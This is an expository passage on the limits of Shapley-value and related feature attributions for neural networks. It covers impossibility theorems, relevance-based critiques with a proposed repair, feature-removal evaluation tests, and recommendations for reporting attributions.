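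Bassan and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is harder for a single input than for all inputs together. At the input (1, 1), the function x1 OR x2 has two smallest sufficient sets, because either feature alone guarantees an output of 1. The number of minimal sets for one input can grow exponentially with the number of features, and a search may have to compare them. Globally, there is always exactly one minimal set, which for OR contains both features.

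A program can therefore find the global set by trying to drop each feature once, in any order, and checking whether the rest are still sufficient. Each check is a hard problem (coNP-complete), but network verification tools can solve it for some networks. The local problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which most computer scientists believe is even harder.

For linear classifiers, the order is reversed. Finding the smallest local set is fast because the weights show how much each feature contributes to one prediction, but finding the smallest global set is coNP-complete.

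These results don't imply that global Shapley values are easier to compute than local ones. Shapley values depend on how much the output changes across all coalitions, so computing them is closer to counting than to finding one sufficient set. Bassan and colleagues studied the problem of fixing some of a ReLU network's input features and computing what fraction of the possible values for the rest leave the prediction unchanged. They found that the local and global versions of this problem are equally hard.

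## What the scores let a reader predict

People usually read Shapley scores to predict something, but the definition of a Shapley value does not justify the following inferences. A rejected loan applicant who sees a negative score for income may expect a slightly higher income to raise the output. A doctor may ignore a measurement because its score is near zero. Another reader may expect that changing the highest-scoring feature would reverse a decision and that changing a low-scoring one would not. The neuron in the running example, max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1), shows how the inferences from zero and low scores can fail at (1, 1), where it outputs 2.

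With the baseline (1, 0), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. The zero means only that x1 equals its baseline value. A reader who ignored x1 because of its score would miss that raising it by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, twice the effect of the same change in x2, and that lowering it to 0 lowers the output to 0.

With the baseline (0, 0), the scores for x1 and x2 are 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose a bank accepts applicants whose output is above 1.25. Changing x2 to 0 lowers the output to 1, so the bank rejects the applicant. A reader who subtracted x2's score from the original output would get 1.5 and wrongly predict that the bank would still accept the applicant.

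In a linear model under the marginal rule, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average (value minus average), so a below-average income gets a negative score even if its weight is positive. Dividing the score by that difference recovers the weight, unless the difference is zero. No such calculation is reliable for a general network.

### Many functions with the same score

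*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formally analyzes what scores let a reader predict about how the output changes when a feature moves within some distance of its current value. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the scores sum to the output minus the average output over the references. Linearity, as the paper defines it, means that when a model is a sum of one term per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole model.

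If the output depends on a single feature, these properties require that feature's score to equal the output at the input being explained minus the average output over the reference inputs. The function's shape elsewhere doesn't affect the score. The table shows four functions of one feature, explained at x = 1 with baseline 0. A small ReLU network can compute any of them.

| Function | Score | Change in output if x rises by 0.1 |
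|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | +0.1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −0.1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| max(x, 1 − x) | 0 | +0.1 |

The three functions that score 1 each respond differently to a small increase in x. The functions x and max(x, 1 − x) are identical between 0.5 and 1.5, but their scores differ because max(x, 1 − x) equals 1 at the baseline.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the references lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that follow any chosen shape within that range and consist of a few linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

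### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Any rule for deciding has two success rates: its lowest probability of being right over all the models that rise, and its lowest over all the models that fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{success}_{\text{rising}} + \text{success}_{\text{falling}} \le 1$$

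Suppose a rising model and a falling model have the same score. A rule based on the scores must then answer "rising" with the same probability p for both, so it is right with probability p about the rising model and 1 − p about the falling one. These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for tossing a coin (1/2 + 1/2) or always answering "rising" (1 + 0), so no rule based on the scores can beat rules that ignore them. The same argument covers any other pair of behaviours, such as a feature that matters and one that doesn't.

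The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models. A rule that worked for 99% of the networks people train would still fail the test if the remaining 1% included a suitable pair. The theorem therefore leaves open whether scores are useful on trained networks, but it shows that if they are, completeness and linearity can't be the reason.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues with its own impossibility result, describing their functions as complex and its own as simple, with one group of correlated features. This makes their theorem seem weaker than it is, since the functions in their proof need only a few linear pieces. The more useful difference is that *Sum-of-Parts* also has a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones.

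Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, using models of the form a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the sign of the score at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope there between a quarter and a half of the time, provided that the average of xⁿ over the references lies between 1/2 and 1. That condition isn't quite sufficient. With n = 2 and references at 0.8 and −0.8, the signs differ for about 31% of models, but with a single reference at 0.8 they differ for only about 2%. The reported range does hold if the references also average zero. The example also shows how much more a reader can learn about the slope from a score when the reference is close to the input.

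### The experiments with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks are easier to interpret than the worst case, using five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test inputs per network. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded the outputs. The two tasks were to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

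SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, the plain gradient, and an average of gradients at nearby points sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

To predict direction, Bilodeau and colleagues treated a score above some threshold as a sign that raising the feature would help. As the example of below-average income shows, this can fail even for a linear model, because a marginal score has the wrong sign half the time if inputs lie equally often above and below the average. A fairer rule would divide each score by the feature's signed distance from its reference. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation, since it did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline, where the distance is never negative, than with the average. But even then it often performed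 close to chance, so the sign problem probably doesn't fully explain the failures. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the rule because people use it, and their experiment is convincing as a warning against that practice.

The image results are harder to interpret because the scores and the test didn't use quite the same features. The SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels, while the test changed one pixel at a time.

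### Asking the network directly

To predict how specific changes to the input will affect the output, a reader can define the task and then run the model on those changes. For small enough changes, the gradient is sufficient, and in a ReLU network its prediction is exact until the input reaches the edge of its linear region.

Predicting the effect of larger changes requires a limit on how fast the output can vary. Suppose the output can't change by more than one unit per unit of input, and the user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. Four evenly spaced runs can be enough to rule this out. Any point where the output had changed by 0.01 would lie within 0.00625 of one of the four runs, and the output in that run would have changed by at least 0.00375. If the change is smaller than that in all four runs, a change of 0.01 is impossible.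 If it is 0.01 or more in any run, then raising the feature can change the output that much. If the largest change falls between those two values, the user needs more runs.

The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features can change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random runs detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. KernelSHAP used as many runs to explain 20 features in the earlier example, but here they are used to answer only one question. A trained network's output may also change by much more than one unit per unit of input, which requires more runs.

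A loan applicant who wants to reverse a decision by changing her savings and credit limit, too, needs to know what the network would output after those changes, not each feature's share of its present output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that continuous attribution methods, including SHAP, can also fail for this purpose near the boundary between two decisions, where the right direction of change should switch abruptly.

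### Whether the axioms are the right ones

Bilodeau and colleagues partly blame completeness. It requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the average reference output, and that difference is generally irrelevant to what happens if someone changes a feature slightly. The dummy axiom, which gives a score of zero to any feature that has no effect on the output, is closer to what users want, but a feature that scores zero may still change the output a great deal.

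Kumar and colleagues raised the mismatch in 2020, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the paper gives simple cases where SHAP can be calculated exactly and the scores still disagree with human intuition. Because an attribution method should sometimes correct intuition, a failed prediction about the network is better evidence against it than such a disagreement. The next group of critics gives a precise example of a failed prediction.

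### Features that decide nothing and still score

Logicians call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, meaning that dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction, and changing it is never part of a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva showed that even when Shapley values are computed exactly, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score or outscore a relevant one, and a relevant feature can score zero. Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proved that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

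A very small case comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. It is a regression tree with two inputs, each 0 or 1, but a network can compute it too, using the neuron max(0, x2 − x1) from the opening section:

f(x1, x2) = 1.5·x1 − 0.5 + 2·max(0, x2 − x1)

Suppose a network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, outputs −0.5 at (0, 0), 1.5 at (0, 1), and 1 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1). When x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x2. If all four input pairs are equally common, the coalition values at (1, 1) are 0.75 for no features, 1 for {x1}, 1.25 for {x2} and 1 for both. The Shapley values at (1, 1) are therefore 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

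The average score for x1 is zero because two effects cancel. Its score is 0.5 compared with (0, 0), −0.5 compared with (0, 1), and zero compared with each of the other two inputs. Someone who saw the separate comparisons would know that x1 mattered, but a user normally sees only the average.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a three-feature example in which the feature that determines the output again scores 0, while a feature that can't change the output scores −0.5.

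Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, also checked other people's published models. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, at least one irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs, or 20%. In a tree for judging whether fruit is ripe, this happened for 82 of 486, or 17%. For five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs they tested.

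The percentages for the two trees count every combination of feature values equally, including some that may never occur in a patient. All the percentages count any reversed pair, however low in the ranking. For one patient, age together with either vomiting or place of residence determined the diagnosis. Age had the largest score, 0.36, as it should. The absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) was irrelevant but scored −0.14, while vomiting and residence scored 0.04 each. The petechiae score is reasonable as a comparison between absence and presence, because absence makes this diagnosis less likely across all inputs, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know which findings could change the prediction.

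### The dispute and the proposed repair

Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections to their critique. One is that their examples are artificial. They reply that a single counterexample refutes a theory, and they point to the published trees. Another is that other value functions exist, and they reply that baselines did even worse in their initial experiments on Boolean classifiers. The most serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. They reply that if a decisive feature gets zero and an irrelevant one gets the highest score, they cannot see what the scores could mean that would not mislead people.

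The sums over separate references provide such a meaning, so this reply goes too far. But Huang and Marques-Silva are right about the claims made for the method. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The two-input example contradicts that statement if "influence on the prediction" is taken in its ordinary sense.

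In later work with Létoffé, they keep the Shapley formula and attribute the problem to the value function. They propose replacing the average output with a quantity based on whether the prediction stays the same. The table gives the scores for the two-input example at (1, 1).

| Value of a coalition | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| average output | 0 | 0.25 |
| share of inputs with the same prediction | 0.5 | 0 |
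| 1 if the same prediction is certain, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

Létoffé and colleagues prove that, under the certainty rule, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The share rule doesn't guarantee this, and it changes nothing when a yes-or-no classifier answers yes, but it is easy to run in the existing SHAP software. On six small trees with more than two classes, the ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did.

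Calculating the certainty rule's scores is NP-hard even for some types of Boolean circuit whose ordinary Shapley values can be calculated quickly. The scores also lose information, because they are never negative and ignore the size of any change in the output.

The scores also depend on the user's decision threshold. In the running example, the neuron's inputs are 0 or 1, and the point being explained is (1, 1). If the decision is "yes" above 0.5, x1 alone guarantees a "yes", so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. If the threshold is 1.5, both features are necessary and each scores 0.5. These scores suit a user who wants to know what keeps a decision from changing, but not one who wants to know what changed a price estimate.

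*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) compares a prototype of the corrected scores with ordinary SHAP scores for 50 inputs from each of several tabular datasets. It measures how much their rankings overlap and reports "essentially no correlation" between the two. The choice of value function therefore changes rankings in practice too, although some of the difference may come from errors in estimating the SHAP scores.

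### Tests that remove features

Researchers often judge an attribution by removing features and measuring how the output changes. In a deletion test, they mask features in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and a good ranking should make the output fall quickly. In an insertion test, they start with everything masked and restore the highest-ranked features first, and a good ranking should make the output rise quickly.

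Both tests need a mask, and the scores also depend on one. At the input (1, 1), the scores for the neuron in the running example rank x1 first with the baseline (0, 0) and x2 first with the baseline (1, 0). The table shows the neuron's output after deleting only the top-ranked feature, so a lower output is better.

| Ranking under test | Test masks with (0, 0) | Test masks with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
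| x1 first, from scores with baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| x2 first, from scores with baseline (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Each ranking outperforms the other when the test uses the baseline used to compute it. An insertion test gives the same result. From the baseline (0, 0), restoring x1 raises the output to 1 and restoring x2 leaves it at 0. From (1, 0), restoring x1 changes nothing and restoring x2 raises the output from 1 to 2.

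A deletion test reads values v(S) from a game. If the test uses the same mask as the attribution method, those values come from the same game that produced the scores. The test can still show whether one number per feature summarises the game well, or whether an estimator has found the right order, but not whether the mask was sensible. A comparison between methods should therefore repeat the test with several masks, including some that none of the methods used. If the winner changes with the mask, the test has measured how well each method's mask matches the test's mask.

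Missingness bias adds to the problem, because the mask itself may lower the output, rather than the loss of information. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues tried to remove this effect with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which masks the highest-ranked features throughout the data and trains a new network on what remains. Because the new network is trained on masked data, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed features carried information. Sridhar and colleagues note that retraining takes a lot of computation and is only possible for someone who can modify the model.

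Retraining also means that the test no longer measures which features the original network relied on. In the copied-feature model, f = x1, marginal scores correctly rank x1 above its copy x2. When x1 is removed, the new network learns to use x2 and is just as accurate, so the test would count the correct ranking as a failure. The new network can also learn to identify the class from the positions of the masks alone, for example if a method tends to mask the top of the image for one class and the bottom for another.

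### When methods disagree

Since there is no neutral test, users often compare several methods and trust what the methods agree on, but they may not agree on much. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With five features, swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth gives a correlation of exactly 0.5, so disagreement of this size can easily change which feature ranks first.

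The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what a user can infer from a complete and linear method, and it would hold even if all such methods agreed. In the table of one-feature functions, for example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give identical scores in every row, but a reader can't infer the slope from either. Sarpong and Commey connect the theorem to disagreement between methods, but they wrongly summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, making disagreement unavoidable.

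Agreement between two attribution methods is weak evidence that a score supports a particular prediction. The methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they may use different references, or one may measure contrast while the other measures sensitivity. A reader has to know what each method measures before comparing their rankings.

### What to report with a score

For a Shapley score, a reader needs at least the following information. The right-hand column fills it in for the scores 1.5 and 0.5.

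| What to state | In the running example |
|---|---|
| the output explained | the neuron's output at (1, 1), which is 2 |
| the reference | the single baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0 |
| the value function | the output with absent features set to the baseline |
| the feature grouping | x1 and x2 separately |
| the estimator and its error | exact calculation over all four coalitions |

A feature's share of the credit can depend on which output is explained, even when the network and the input stay the same. Suppose a classifier computes a raw score of 4·x1 + 2·x2 and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), x1 gets 67% of the credit for the raw score but 60% of the credit for the probability.

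When features interact, grouping them can change their total score. If an output of 1 requires three features together, each scores 1/3. If the user treats two of them as one feature, that pair scores 1/2, not 2/3. Similarly, the score of a block of pixels in a photograph may not equal the sum of the pixels' scores.

The error estimate should cover the sampling of background rows as well as coalitions. When the background has many rows, it also helps to show how much each score varies between them. In the two-input example, this would have shown that the zero for x1 is the average of +0.5 and −0.5.

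Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the choices that define a method, which they group under five headings: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The value function and the reference are also in the table above. The other three matter mainly for other methods: Integrated Gradients follows a path, LIME samples perturbations around the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation conserves a quantity as it passes credit backwards. A reader of Shapley scores also needs to know the grouping and the estimation error, which are not among the five headings.

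The work of Bilodeau and colleagues suggests adding one more entry for the prediction the score is supposed to support. "Income scored −0.2 compared with accepted applicants" describes a calculation, while "A higher income would have led to acceptance" is a claim about the network. Anyone who makes the second claim should report the network's outputs for some higher incomes.
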